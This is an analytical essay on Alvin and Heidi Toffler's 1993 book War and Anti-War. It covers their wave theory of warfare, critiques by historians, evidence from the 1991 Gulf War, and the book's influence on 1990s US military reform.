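# War and Anti-War (1993): Alvin and Heidi Toffler on information-age warfare

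## The argument: societies fight the way they make wealth

In *War and Anti-War* (1993), the American writers Alvin and Heidi Toffler argued that societies fight the way they make wealth. In their account, farming had shaped the wars of agrarian states and factory production had shaped the two world wars, so an economy based on information would lead to wars that also depended on it.

The Tofflers were a married couple and futurists who wrote forecasts of social and technological change for a wide public. Their first great success, *Future Shock* (1970), dealt with the strain of too much change in too short a time. According to Global Policy's *The Annotated Toffler*, publishers have printed over 15 million copies in more than 50 countries. *The Third Wave* (1980) covered the whole of history and supplied the scheme that *War and Anti-War* applies. Alvin dedicated *The Third Wave* to Heidi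 and wrote in it that her share in the book was far more than a colleague's, but she had no byline until later. The couple turned to the subject of war after they learned that a group of American generals was reading *The Third Wave*.

The Tofflers published an early version of the argument in the Los Angeles Times essay *A New Theory of Warfare* in March 1991, days after the Gulf War ceasefire. Alvin Toffler put it most briefly in a 1993 *Wired* interview with the futurist Peter Schwartz, quoted in Elon University's database of predictions: "The way you make war is the way you make wealth." If you change how you make wealth, he went on, "you inevitably change the way you make war". He added that anyone who changes how they make war ought to think about changing how they make peace too, which is what "anti-war" in the title refers to.

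### Three waves and their wars

The Tofflers use "wave" to mean a change so large that it brings about a new civilisation. First Wave civilisation is agrarian, Second Wave civilisation is industrial, and Third Wave civilisation is based on information. The Tofflers argue that each has its own *war-form*, or typical way of fighting.

The Tofflers argue that farming, which began the First Wave about ten thousand years ago, also began war. Nomads and hunters fought for revenge or for game, but the Tofflers reserve the word "war" for a clash between organised states. War in this sense required both a state and a surplus worth taking, and agriculture produced both. Agriculture also tightly limited fighting. Surpluses were so small that more than 90% of people had to work the land, and a family that lost a son to the army faced ruin. Rulers therefore assembled armies as the need arose, and a medieval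 lord on the offensive could keep his men in the field for only 40 days a year. Soldiers lived off the land and carried weapons that, like farm tools, were not standardised and relied on muscle power. Victorious generals were often paid in land. Spinuzzi (2010), in *Reading :: War and Anti-War*, a summary with page references, adds that in the book's account such armies fought to annex land and labour or to wreck the enemy's farming.

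Industry brought uniformity. In the *Wired* interview Toffler ties mass production to mass conscription and the machine gun, and in the book the Tofflers add standardised training, organisation and doctrine. The aims of war also grew. Gleeson and Worley (1998), in *Future Conflict*, a survey for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US Department of Defense, note that Second Wave armies aimed to defeat the whole society behind the opposing force. Industrial states also fought colonial wars for raw materials. In the Tofflers' phrase, mass production brought mass destruction, and they give figures of 137,000 civilian deaths a month in the First World War and 388,000 a month in the Second. A former bomber navigator repeated these figures in a letter to the Los Angeles Times, *Tofflers on New Warfare Theory*.

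Third Wave war targets an enemy's knowledge by attacking command posts, communications and the other means by which the enemy knows what is going on, which may lie far behind any front line. Toffler dated the start of this war-form to the late 1970s and early 1980s. The least developed part of the scheme is its account of what a Third Wave country would fight for. The Tofflers held that such a country has no need to seize territory, as Overton (2023) recalls in a retrospective for the US Army War College, and they suggested that it might sell military protection to others as one more service.

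| | First Wave | Second Wave | Third Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of wealth | Land | Mass-produced goods | Knowledge |
| Aim of war | Land, labour, stored food | Raw materials; defeat of a whole enemy society | Unclear, but not new territory |
| Armies and weapons | Part-time levies with hand weapons of no standard pattern | Mass conscripts with uniform factory-made weapons | Highly trained soldiers with precise weapons and sensors |
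| Victory | Captured land or ruined harvests | Destruction on a mass scale | An enemy who can no longer see or give orders |

### From the workplace to the battlefield

The Tofflers base their case for a Third Wave war-form on a series of parallels between the new economy and the new way of fighting. They call the economic change *demassification*, the move from uniform mass production to small, varied and customised output. Its counterpart in war is the replacement of saturation raids with precise strikes. If mass production gave armies the power to destroy on a mass scale, customised production should let them destroy selectively.

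Toffler also drew a parallel between markets and war, telling *Wired*, "We're going to niche economies and niche warfare." He meant many kinds of small conflict, in which states would use special forces against enemies such as terrorists and drug lords because they could not retaliate on a large scale. He also expected assassination to return, and compared it to the methods of the Medici. He said high technology was re-creating conditions from before the industrial age.

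Firms were also giving more decisions to people lower in the hierarchy, and the Tofflers saw armies doing the same with field commanders. In both business and war, knowledge can substitute for materials. A company that knows demand better can keep less stock in its warehouse, and an air force that knows exactly where a target is, and can hit it, needs fewer bombs and fewer aircraft to carry them.

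*War and Anti-War* argues that knowledge is so important in war that a military or a state needs a *knowledge strategy*, a coordinated plan for how it gains, uses, spreads and protects what it knows. The Tofflers wanted this plan to join training, precision weapons, espionage and propaganda, which armed forces had handled separately. The plan also had to include civilians, because a military draws on the knowledge of the society around it, and the book describes soldier and civilian as "informationally intertwined".

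Some of these likenesses are stronger than others. Substitution is a real mechanism, and it works for the same reason in a warehouse and in a bomber. The likeness between niche markets and niche wars is weaker, because the shared word "niche" doesn't establish a connection between them. Niche markets grew because flexible machinery made short production runs cheap, while the Tofflers themselves trace niche threats to the end of the single great threat of war between the superpowers and to states' loss of their monopoly on violence.

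Flatter command is doubtful for a different reason. In *Some Cautionary Thoughts on Information Warfare*, the military historians DiNardo and Hughes (1995) point out that better communications have always tempted leaders to interfere. Their examples include Lyndon Johnson, who all but ran the defence of Khe Sanh in Vietnam from a sand table in the White House basement. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the nineteenth century, gave his subordinates wide freedom because orders travelled badly, and he pitied any commander with a telegraph wire attached to his back. The same network can let a captain make decisions or let a president make them for him, and which of these happens depends on habit and discipline, not on the economy.

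### A strict test, and a forecast

The Tofflers define "military revolution" narrowly. On page 34 of the 1995 edition, they reserve the term for when a new civilisation challenges the old one and an entire society transforms itself, forcing its armed forces to change at every level at once: technology, culture, organisation, strategy, tactics, training, doctrine and logistics. Neither gunpowder nor the tank would qualify on its own. By this definition, there were only two military revolutions before the present one.

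Others at the time used the idea more loosely. A 1993 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defined the revolution as a fundamental advance in "technology, doctrine or organization" that makes existing methods of war obsolete (quoted in Jablonsky, *US Military Doctrine and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, 1994). Because of the "or", a new missile alone might satisfy that definition. The Tofflers would want to see schools, firms and the supply system change too, and by that standard even the United States was still in transition in 1993. Toffler called the Gulf War only the "palest, palest little hint" of what was coming.

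Because the waves overlap, all three civilisations existed at once in the 1990s. In Jablonsky's summary, First Wave countries supply food and minerals, Second Wave countries supply cheap labour for mass production, and Third Wave countries rise to dominance through knowledge. From this, the Tofflers predicted that the three groups would collide. Elsewhere in the interview preserved by Elon University, Toffler said the century's master conflict "will not be between cultures but between the three supercivilizations".

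Gleeson and Worley list the ways the waves can combine in war. Two societies of the same wave may fight each other, as the United States and Japan did in the Pacific. Societies of different waves may fight, as in the colonial wars, and they may do so within one country, as in the Tofflers' reading of the American Civil War. A single army may also mix war-forms, as the American-led coalition did in the Gulf when it used both guided weapons and massed armour. The list is useful to a planner who might otherwise prepare for only one kind of enemy, but it is hard to disprove as a forecast because almost any war fits somewhere in it.

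### Cause, common cause or resemblance

"The way you make war is the way you make wealth" could mean at least three things. Changes in production could cause changes in war. Something deeper, such as a new science or a new social order, could reshape both the economy and the army. Or the two could only look alike. Timing helps to distinguish these readings. If production is the cause, the economy should change first. If both have a common cause, the army might change before the economy does. If they only look alike, the changes could come in any order.

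The Tofflers' wording varies on whether a society's way of producing wealth causes its way of making war or the two only resemble each other. In the 1991 essay the forms of war "have paralleled" the forms of production, and on page 35 of the book the way people make war "has reflected the way they work". Both phrases are compatible with mere resemblance. But the Tofflers also write in the essay that agrarian economies "gave rise to" First Wave wars, and the word "inevitably" appears in the *Wired* interview. Their definition of a military revolution, in which a whole society changes and forces its army to follow, suggests that changes in production and war have a common cause. But they define each civilisation by how it makes its wealth, so production is still the underlying cause.

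On balance, the text supports reading the argument as causal, meaning that how a society makes wealth shapes how it fights. The forecast also depends on this reading, because the resemblance between medieval armies and medieval farms is no reason to expect the next army to resemble the next economy unless something about the economy causes the resemblance.

The Tofflers' evidence does not always show that the way a society makes wealth inevitably shapes how it fights. It is strongest for the First Wave, where they can explain exactly how farming limited war: an army of farmers had to go home for the harvest. For the Second Wave, they can explain the factory-made guns and shells more easily than conscription, which was a political decision. For the Third Wave, the timing at least fits, since they date the start of the new economy to the 1950s and the new warfare to some twenty-five years later,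 but a single sequence like this is weak evidence that one inevitably leads to the other.

The book's reviewers mostly passed over this question. Winder (1994), in *Smart armour takes on soft-skin troops*, found the main thesis "shatteringly obvious", though he thought the book provocative and timely. Kirkus Reviews' *War and Anti-War* called it a typically slick production, and the South China Morning Post judged the application of the wave theory to war "an interesting idea though not a complete success". Winder's verdict is fair if the thesis is that armies use what their economies can make. The claim that the economy determines the form of war is much stronger, and historians who looked at it thought it was wrong.

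### The objections from history

In *The Tofflerian Paradox*, published in the US Army journal *Military Review*, Bunker (1995) argued that First Wave and Second Wave war are overgeneralised categories that distort the development of Western warfare. He also argued that they add little to the theory of military revolutions and could become a serious liability, because Army scholars were adopting them on the strength of the Tofflers' reputation. First Wave war, for example, covers both feudal levies, who went home after 40 days, and Roman legions, whose professional soldiers served for decades. Both societies lived by farming, so knowing a society's economic base tells you rather little about its army.

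DiNardo and Hughes disputed particular cases in *War and Anti-War*, which they called "a book full of mistakes". The most damaging mistake concerns Napoleon, whose armies the Tofflers imply were a product of industrial mass production. The two historians reply that this contradicts every established fact about the period. Revolutionary France raised its mass army by decree in 1793, when most of its people still worked the land. The war-form therefore arrived before the economy that, by the Tofflers' theory, should have produced it. Toffler overlooked this gap when he spoke to *Wired* of the coming of the industrial revolution, "particularly the French Revolution and Napoleon", as if these were one event.

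Nationalism raises the same problem of dates. The Tofflers describe it as the ideology of the nation-state, and the nation-state as a product of the industrial revolution. DiNardo and Hughes answer that nation-states were clearly recognisable in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, well before industry took hold. Starting the Second Wave earlier could solve the problem. In Jablonsky's summary, it began within the last 300 years and grew out of Newtonian science as well as industry, while DiNardo and Hughes read the Tofflers as placing its first stirrings in the Renaissance. An earlier start includes Napoleon and the nation-state in the Second Wave, but it also separates the wave from factory production, which was supposed to be the explanation.

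DiNardo and Hughes's objection about the American Civil War is weaker. The Tofflers present the war as an industrial North overrunning an agrarian South, a picture that DiNardo and Hughes say serious scholars have long abandoned. They write that no Confederate army had to surrender because it lacked the means to fight, and that Robert E. Lee's troops had plenty of ammunition even when he surrendered at Appomattox. But they add in a note that Lee's men had been looking for a food train and met an ammunition train by mistake, and that they had more ammunition than their underfed horses could pull. Lee's army therefore had a supply problem, even if it didn't lack firepower. The historian Paul Kennedy, whom Jablonsky quotes, drew a lesson closer to the Tofflers' from the wars of the mid-nineteenth century, including the fighting in Tennessee. He concluded that the losers were the powers that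 had failed to adapt to new weapons, mass armies, railways and telegraphs, and a productive industrial base.

More generally, DiNardo and Hughes call the wave theory "neo-Marxist" because it makes economics drive everything and arranges all of history in stages. The label proves nothing by itself, but it does point to the theory's neglect of ideas, which in their account often came before the machines. Theorists worked out strategic bombing before anyone had the aircraft for it, and the German army developed the tactics of 1940 late in the First World War. DiNardo and Hughes also find it odd that enthusiasts for information war should take their inspiration from Sun Tzu, who wrote in agrarian China. If he already understood the value of knowledge in war, the Third Wave may have brought new ways of getting it, but the idea that it matters is hardly new.

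The Tofflers' best reply to these objections is a narrower claim, that an economy limits what forces a society can field and for how long, while politics, ideas and the enemy decide the rest within those limits. Politics gave France its mass army in 1793, but arming and feeding the far larger armies of 1914 took industry. The Tofflers left some room for this reading when they wrote that First Wave armies were "typically" improvised and that not all First Wave wars had economic ends. They also accepted that old war-forms survive beside new ones, as Jablonsky stresses, so an army that mixes the two is consistent with their argument.

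This version is probably true, but it requires the Tofflers to give up the word "inevitably" and most of their forecast. An information economy can build precise, well-connected forces, but it may not do so, and such forces may not win. The Tofflers themselves compared changing a military's doctrine to stopping a tank with marshmallows, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such change is inevitable.

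### The anti-war half

The Tofflers reasoned that if each civilisation has its own war-form, it also needs a matching *peace-form*, a set of tools for preventing or limiting violence. First Wave peoples sometimes let two champions fight in place of their armies, like David and Goliath. Second Wave states wrote laws to protect civilians and medical staff. The Third Wave had no peace-form yet, which the Tofflers called the crisis of the day.

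The Tofflers' proposals rely heavily on information. Publishers Weekly's review, *War and Anti-War* (1993), highlighted a rapid-reaction broadcasting force that could send news anywhere in the world. The Los Angeles Times' mocking review, *Let's Do Something About War, OK?* (1993), listed more: radio ships off the Balkans as Yugoslavia broke up in war, a $1 million bounty for turning in a nuclear smuggler, and "peace corporations" that would profit by reducing casualties. The Tofflers expected little of the United Nations because, they wrote, it was a club of nation-states in a world that businesses, religious movements and ethnic groups would increasingly shape.

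Overton finds that governments and others have since tried all of the main proposals in part, with mixed results. Connecting people spread disinformation and videos of beheadings along with the news. One great power has invaded a neighbour that posed no threat to it, so the desire for territory did not end with the industrial age. Overton cites a count of 43 state-based conflicts in 1993, none of them between states, and 56 conflicts 28 years later, three of them between states. Those totals are little evidence for or against the proposals, since nobody carried them out in full and, as Overton concedes, nobody can count the wars that did not happen.

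## The 1991 Gulf War as the book's main evidence

The Tofflers' main evidence for Third Wave war was the campaign of early 1991 in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. The coalition attacked from the air for more than five weeks, then launched a ground offensive that lasted 100 hours. The Tofflers present the war as the first major test of a doctrine whose creators had read *The Third Wave*. They use it as evidence both that the new war-form exists and that their own theory helped bring it about. These two claims need separate evidence, because an army could fight in the new way without having read the Tofflers.

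### The generals and the book

The Tofflers describe General Don Morelli, who worked on doctrine at the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, as the link between *The Third Wave* and the war. They say he sought them out in the early 1980s and briefed them on how the Army meant to fight. Alvin Toffler told Catholic Exchange in 2001 that the generals wanted to leave industrial mass warfare behind for something closer to what was happening in the economy. In January 1991 a cruise missile flew into the Iraqi Air Ministry in Baghdad. Toffler said the strike symbolised many of the changes Morelli had described ten or eleven years earlier, and that he and Heidi decided they had to write about it.

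Morelli's superior was General Donn Starry, a tank officer who led the command from 1977 to 1981. The command developed AirLand Battle under Starry, and the Army made it official doctrine in 1982.

### What AirLand Battle changed

The US Army developed AirLand Battle to solve a problem in West Germany. Soviet forces planned to attack in echelons, with fresh divisions arriving as the ones ahead wore out. The Army's 1976 manual, known as Active Defense, concentrated on stopping the divisions in front. Starry had helped write it, and then had to make it work in the field when he took command of V Corps, which guarded part of the border. In interviews collected in *Press On! Selected Works of General Donn A. Starry Volume II* (2009), he recalled that he and his commanders took six or seven months to become satisfied that they could hold. That left the follow-on echelons, which were the corps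 commander's responsibility but would stretch back too far for him to see or hit.

The new doctrine dealt with them in stages:

- **Seeing deep.** A defence contractor, Joe Braddock, was studying how to find distant targets for nuclear weapons. Starry asked why the same methods couldn't find targets for ordinary missiles. The eventual result was JSTARS, an aircraft whose radar could follow moving vehicles 200 or 300 kilometres away.
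- **Striking deep.** Aircraft, missiles and attack helicopters would hit reserves and command posts before the reserves reached the front. Destroying every tank was unnecessary. It was enough to delay the second echelon and upset the order of its attack.
- **Taking the initiative at the front.** Smaller units, with more leaders for the number of soldiers, would use the time gained to surprise the enemy or counterattack.
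- **Synchronising the two fights.** A commander might begin with the deep attack, as the coalition did in 1991, or let the enemy commit himself first. Either way, he had to plan both together, and the Army had to plan with the Air Force.

Starry thought Active Defense had made the Soviets more vulnerable to this kind of attack. Soviet planners shortened their timetables to break through before the Americans could settle into their defences, which meant packing rear units close behind the front. Those units were then better targets for an enemy that could see that far. Starry had a stake in this account, but he said Russian officers had confirmed parts of it to him.

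### How much the doctrine owed to Toffler

Starry's papers support part of the Tofflers' account. In an August 1982 letter to Toffler, printed in *Press On! Selected Works of General Donn A. Starry Volume I* (2009), he wrote that *The Third Wave* had struck him when he read it in 1980. He said the Army had to "shuck off the second wave cocoon", and he linked Toffler's ideas to both AirLand Battle and AirLand 2000, a longer-range study of future war. He was more guarded in a 1983 speech to tank officers. He told them he didn't know whether he believed everything in the book, but that after reading it he and his staff had begun to write AirLand 2000, and had then called Toffler to point out that he had left out the military.

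DiNardo and Hughes had doubted that the generals were influenced at all, because a search of military journals turned up few citations of *The Third Wave*. The letter and the speech show that they were too sceptical. But Starry said he began AirLand 2000 after reading the book, whereas the Army used AirLand Battle in the Gulf, and the central idea of that doctrine predates the book. Starry encountered the problem of the second echelon at V Corps in 1976 and 1977, about three years before *The Third Wave* came out. His article on how the doctrine arose, *To Change an Army*, appeared seven months after the letter to Toffler. It discusses the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the German tank pioneers but never mentions Toffler. The index to the two volumes of Starry's papers, more than 1,300 pages in all, lists Toffler twice.

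Other historians trace AirLand Battle to other sources. Kaufman (2012), in *Continuity and Evolution*, a monograph for the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, follows the doctrine through Starry's own career and argues that it grew out of the 1976 manual, which most accounts treat as a failure the Army discarded. Furse (2024), in *Fighting Smart*, identifies a different theorist as an influence, the psychiatrist James Miller. At a cocktail party in late 1977, Miller told Starry about living systems theory, which holds that everything from a cell to a society survives by processing matter, energy and information. Starry sent officers to work with Miller, and by 1978 he was writing that the Army would lose its first battles unless it grasped the idea. He therefore had a theory of the army as an organisation that runs on information two years before he could have read Toffler's.

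In his letter to Toffler, Starry copied out a list of industrial habits that had become constraints on the Army, including "synchronization." Eleven years later, however, he told an Army historian that synchronization was the important idea in the deep-battle part of AirLand Battle. Toffler meant making everyone work to the same clock, as a factory whistle does, while Starry meant timing two fights against one enemy. Still, the shared word suggests that Starry had borrowed Toffler's vocabulary for a doctrine he had reached independently.

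DiNardo and Hughes are harsher, writing that the book's account of AirLand Battle leaves out the doctrine's most important elements, ignores its purpose and credits the wrong people. The last charge is only half right, since Kaufman's study, like the Tofflers' book, puts Starry at the centre. Morelli's part is easier to overrate. He often gave the briefing on the doctrine and chose its name, arguing among other things that "air" comes before "land" in the alphabet, but the 1976 manual already had a chapter called AirLand Battle. Focusing on these two men leaves little room for General William DePuy, who directed the 1976 manual, or Huba Wass de Czege, a primary author of the one that replaced it.

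The criticism about purpose is stronger. The Army wanted to beat a larger Soviet force in Germany, and Starry wrote in his letter that the aim was to "fight outnumbered and win". A change in the American economy may have supplied the radars and computers, but the Army wanted them because it was outnumbered.

### Two wars at once

The Tofflers set up their reading of the Gulf War in a passage headed *The Revolutionary Premise*. They argue that armies competed for centuries to reach further, move faster and hit harder, and that all three kinds of progress reached their limits in the twentieth century. Missiles and refuelled bombers could reach almost any point on earth. Conventional weapons had become 100,000 times deadlier since the start of the industrial revolution. Their example for speed is a laser, still under development in 1991, whose beam travels as fast as anything can. If the argument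 is right, an army that wants an advantage must look for it elsewhere, and better knowledge of what to hit is an obvious place to look.

The Tofflers saw two wars going on at once in the Gulf. One was an industrial war, in which B-52s, bombers that first flew in 1952, dropped unguided bombs on Iraqi soldiers in their trenches, and large tank forces followed. The other was an information-age war, in which cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft targeted command posts, telephone exchanges and radar.

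Other writers saw the second war too. Reason's *Cybernetic War* (1991), published two and a half years before the Tofflers' book, took its title from the Greek word for a helmsman. It argued that precise weapons let an army steer away from civilians, and that the bombing of command centres aimed to blind Iraq's commanders. Alan Campen, who edited the essay collection *The First Information War*, went further. He wrote, in a line quoted by DiNardo and Hughes, that the outcome depended as much on "superior management of knowledge" as on people or weapons.

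The Tofflers' account is more careful than Campen's because they admit that much of the fighting was old-fashioned. It is also harder to test, because the coalition used both old-fashioned and information-age warfare, and its victory doesn't show which was responsible.

### Nine thousand bombs, or one

The book's most striking evidence for the second war is a comparison of what it took to destroy a single target:

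| | Sorties | Bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War (B-17) | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Vietnam | 95 | 190 |
| 1991 (F-117) | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic behind these fantastic-looking figures is simple. Bombs scatter over an area that grows with the square of the typical miss distance, so if they usually land twice as far from a small target, it takes about four times as many to hit it. A bomb ten times as accurate can therefore replace about a hundred, and one a hundred times as accurate can replace about ten thousand. Guidance that cuts the typical miss from most of a kilometre to a few metres is enough to explain the whole table.

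The table describes what one guided bomb could do, but most of the bombs used in 1991 were unguided. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned, American aircraft used about 227,000 bombs and missiles against ground targets, of which some 17,000, or between 7 and 8 percent, were guided. B-52s alone delivered nearly a third of the tonnage. Of the two kinds of war the Tofflers describe, the Gulf War was overwhelmingly the industrial kind when measured by the number of weapons dropped.

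Counting weapons understates the importance of guided ones, because an air force needs fewer of them. A better test is whether they performed as their makers and users claimed. The US General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, examined this in *Operation Desert Storm: Evaluation of the Air Campaign* (1997). The Defense Department had reported that 80 percent of the bombs dropped by F-117s hit their targets, but the auditors put the figure between 41 and 60 percent. Cloud, smoke and humidity had interfered with the sensors that guided the bombs. The auditors also rejected the slogan "one target, one bomb" because, where they had data, pilots had dropped an average of about four laser-guided bombs on each target.

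These two findings are consistent. If each bomb has an even chance of hitting, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, a planner needs four bombs to be more than 90 percent sure of at least one hit. Using four bombs instead of one lowers the Tofflers' ratio from 9,000 to 2,250, which is still an enormous gain in accuracy. The advertising was false, but the book holds up well on this narrow point.

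The Tofflers saw accurate bombs as a way to cut Iraq's leaders off from their army by hitting command posts and communications. The coalition hit many of the right buildings, but the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* found that the bombing disrupted communications between the leaders and the army without severing them. Iraq had spare lines and buried cables, and in the last week of February Baghdad could still order its troops to leave Kuwait.

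### The launchers nobody could find

The hunt for Iraq's mobile missile launchers went much worse. The launchers were trucks, which their crews hid before a launch and drove away soon after. Iraq fired roughly 90 Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and at coalition forces and cities in the Gulf. One killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

American satellites could detect the flash of a missile launch, and aircraft patrolled the desert waiting for one. The survey counted 42 occasions when patrolling crews saw a missile go up. The crews could locate the launcher well enough to attack it in only eight of those cases. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers during the war, but the survey could not confirm any of these claims. Many of the wrecks were probably decoys or ordinary lorries. DiNardo and Hughes also conclude that the coalition probably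 failed to find and kill a single mobile launcher "for all the technological wizardry and intelligence at our disposal".

The patrols may have done some good by making Iraqi crews hide more and fire less. But this was the kind of contest the Tofflers described, in which each side's success depended on what it knew, and the coalition mostly lost it despite having satellites. Guided bombs are useful only when someone can locate the target. Planners could study telephone exchanges for months because they did not move, but the sensors of 1991 could not find a truck that had a few minutes' head start.

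### Why so few of them died

The coalition's low death rate was the main thing to explain about the 1991 war. Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), put the rate at fewer than one death for every 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its quick victory of 1967. The usual explanations were that air power had broken the Iraqi army beforehand, that American technology was overwhelming, or that the Iraqis were bad soldiers. Biddle argued that none of these alone could explain it.

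Air power could not explain the coalition's low losses, because many Iraqi armoured units survived the bombing and some of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, stood and fought. Better tanks could not explain them either, because US Marines attacked in older tanks and thinly armoured vehicles, and their losses were about as light as those of Army units with the newest equipment. Iraqi incompetence was not a sufficient explanation, since other badly led armies had inflicted heavier losses in wars they lost.

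Biddle's answer was that technology and unequal skill multiplied each other's effects. His main case was the battle of 73 Easting on 26 February, named after a line on the map, where American cavalry ran into Republican Guard armour in defensive positions during a sandstorm that kept most aircraft away. The Americans had thermal sights, which detect heat and so work at night and through blowing sand, and they destroyed the Iraqi force with almost no loss. But Iraqi mistakes had made their task far easier. The Iraqis had heaped sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the loose sand showed the Americans where to aim but could not stop a modern tank round. They had also failed to post sentries far enough forward to warn the crews. Biddle simulated the battle on a computer, changing one factor at a time. American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis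 corrected their mistakes, and also rose when the simulated Americans lost their technical advantages.

The simulation's results depend on its model of combat, and 73 Easting was only one battle. But the explanation fits what Starry said in 1993, when an Army historian asked him whether the war had shown a new, technological face of war. He replied that Americans always presume technology will win everything, but "technology wins nothing unless it serves some doctrinal purpose." He doubted that the campaign would have gone so well without commanders who had been through the Army's schools while the doctrine was taking shape. Information had been an advantage, but there was so much of it that commanders of battalions, brigades and divisions could not pick out what each of them needed. The Pentagon's research agency was spending over $100 million a year on making information move faster, but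 Starry thought the problem was how it was distributed.

This testimony damages the Tofflers' case because it comes from the general whose work they presented as the origin of Third Wave war. Information still mattered. At 73 Easting, thermal sights showed one side where the enemy was and let it shoot at opponents who could hardly see. But if Biddle is right, such knowledge didn't decide the war by itself, and it wouldn't produce the same result against an army that made fewer mistakes.

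The Tofflers expected Third Wave armies to need highly trained soldiers, so they could reply that skill is part of their theory too. But armies had such soldiers long before there was an information economy. DiNardo and Hughes give the example of the Germans in Normandy in 1944, who often had to fight under radio silence against much larger forces. Sound tactics and good junior leaders let them hold out for almost two months. Although they lacked much of what a modern army would call information, they were a far more dangerous enemy than the Iraqis.

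## The book's influence on US military reform

In the 1990s the American armed forces set out to rebuild themselves around computers, sensors and precision weapons. Reformers called the expected change the *revolution in military affairs* (RMA), meaning combined changes in technology, doctrine and organisation that alter how wars are fought. *War and Anti-War* appeared late in 1993, and Army papers soon used its language. The reforms had older sources, and the theory behind them came from the Soviet Union.

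### A revolution first described in Moscow

In the 1970s the United States adopted what Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, called an "offset strategy". It aimed to make up for the Soviet Union's greater numbers by supporting American weapons with better sensors and communications. Soviet officers worked out the consequences of this strategy before the Americans did. Davis (1996), in *An Information-Based Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes their idea of a "reconnaissance-strike complex", which combines sensors and weapons to find a target and quickly hit it from long range. By the early 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov of the Soviet General Staff feared that the Americans had found a way to counter his armoured forces in Europe. Watts (2011), in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, dates the Soviet discussion to the mid-1970s, several years before *The Third Wave*.

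Andrew Marshall followed this discussion as head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared American military strength with that of rivals. In August 1991 he had Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on his staff, examine whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich concluded that they were. His assessment circulated in July 1992, more than a year before the Tofflers' book, and Krepinevich (2002) published it a decade later as *The Military-Technical Revolution*. He expected the change to take decades and to multiply military effectiveness perhaps tenfold. His list of new kinds of operation began with "information dominance".

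Krepinevich's revolutions are smaller and more frequent than the Tofflers'. He counted at least two earlier in the twentieth century and probably two in the nineteenth, while the Tofflers counted only two in all of history. His main model was the period between the world wars, when Germany, France and Britain could all build tanks but Germany found the better way to organise and use them. The three countries had similar economies, so economics could not explain the difference. The Tofflers added a causal explanation to the American debate by treating the new weapons as one part of a change in civilisation that was also transforming offices and factories.

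Marshall also wanted experts to develop what he called "a shared language and vocabulary" for changes in warfare, so he had panels of them discuss the assessment. Many officers soon took their vocabulary from the Tofflers instead.

### Where the services used the book

The best evidence that the Army took up the theory is its publication *Army Focus 94: Force XXI*. Force XXI was the Army's programme to rebuild itself around digital information, and according to DiNardo and Hughes, the Army formally adopted the wave theory of history in this document. They were warning against a fad and had a motive to exaggerate its spread, but the Army's press material supports their claim. James Der Derian, a scholar of war and media, visited an exercise at Fort Irwin in California for *Wired* in 1994 and found a statement from the Chief of Staff's office in the press kit. In the text preserved by Elon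 University, the office announces that the Information Age, "the Third Wave", is replacing the Industrial Age, and adds, "We have begun to move into Third Wave warfare".

General Gordon Sullivan, the Army's Chief of Staff from 1991 to 1995, also credited the Tofflers by name. In *The Army in the Information Age*, Sullivan and Coroalles (1995) wrote that two conditions defined the Army's situation: the end of the Cold War and the dawn of what the Tofflers had described as the Information Age.

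The book's use in teaching is weaker evidence of influence, since an officer can read a book without believing it. DiNardo and Hughes report that the Army, Air Force and Naval war colleges all assigned *War and Anti-War*, and that Alvin Toffler lectured at the Army and Air Force colleges in two successive years. Some students certainly absorbed its ideas. Ritchie (2000), in *A Scalpel Instead of a Sledgehammer*, a monograph for the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, divides history into ages of hoes, assembly lines and computers, and calls for a "Third Wave Army". Ritchie wrote that Army leaders had embraced the Tofflers for many years. She also adopted their belief that nationalism was fading, citing Argentina's decision to tie its currency to the dollar, a policy Argentina abandoned less than two years after she wrote.

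The Tofflers also wrote the foreword to *In Athena's Camp* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt 1997), a collection that the research organisation RAND prepared for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The editors argue that information technology favours networks over hierarchies. They expect small units that can call in precise missile fire to replace massed armies, and small groups of activists, criminals or terrorists to gain power against states. Davis's essay, which the collection reprints, shows how the two traditions had merged by then. He takes his account of the new weapons from Ogarkov and the offset strategy, but calls the economies behind them "third wave".

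Official language changed quickly in these years. The Air Force's basic doctrine of March 1992 had a forty-page glossary with no entry for information warfare. By October 1996 the service had named information superiority one of its six core competencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Warfare in the Information Age* (1996). The Tofflers' book, Marshall's assessments and most of the studies of the Gulf War all came out between those dates, so the timing cannot show which mattered most.

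### The general's version of the argument

Sullivan's fullest statement of the theory allows a closer test. Sullivan and Dubik (1994), in *War in the Information Age*, begin with business. An industrial firm, they write, works like a machine made of interchangeable parts, human ones included. It makes long runs of a uniform product, and one department finishes its work before the next begins. An information-age firm works as a network. It makes short runs for particular customers, and it succeeds by noticing a need and meeting it before its competitors do. They then apply each change to the Army:

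| | Industrial firm | Information-age firm | Information-age army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Machine | Network | All units share one picture of the battlefield |
| Pace | Long runs, in sequence | Short runs, with steps overlapping | Strikes across a whole theatre at nearly the same time |
| Output | Mass | Made for a particular customer | Precise force from a smaller army |

This scheme depends mainly on the shared picture. If every tank, gun and aircraft crew knows where friendly and enemy forces are, commanders no longer have to wait for reports to climb the hierarchy and orders to come back down. They can observe, decide and act before the enemy does.

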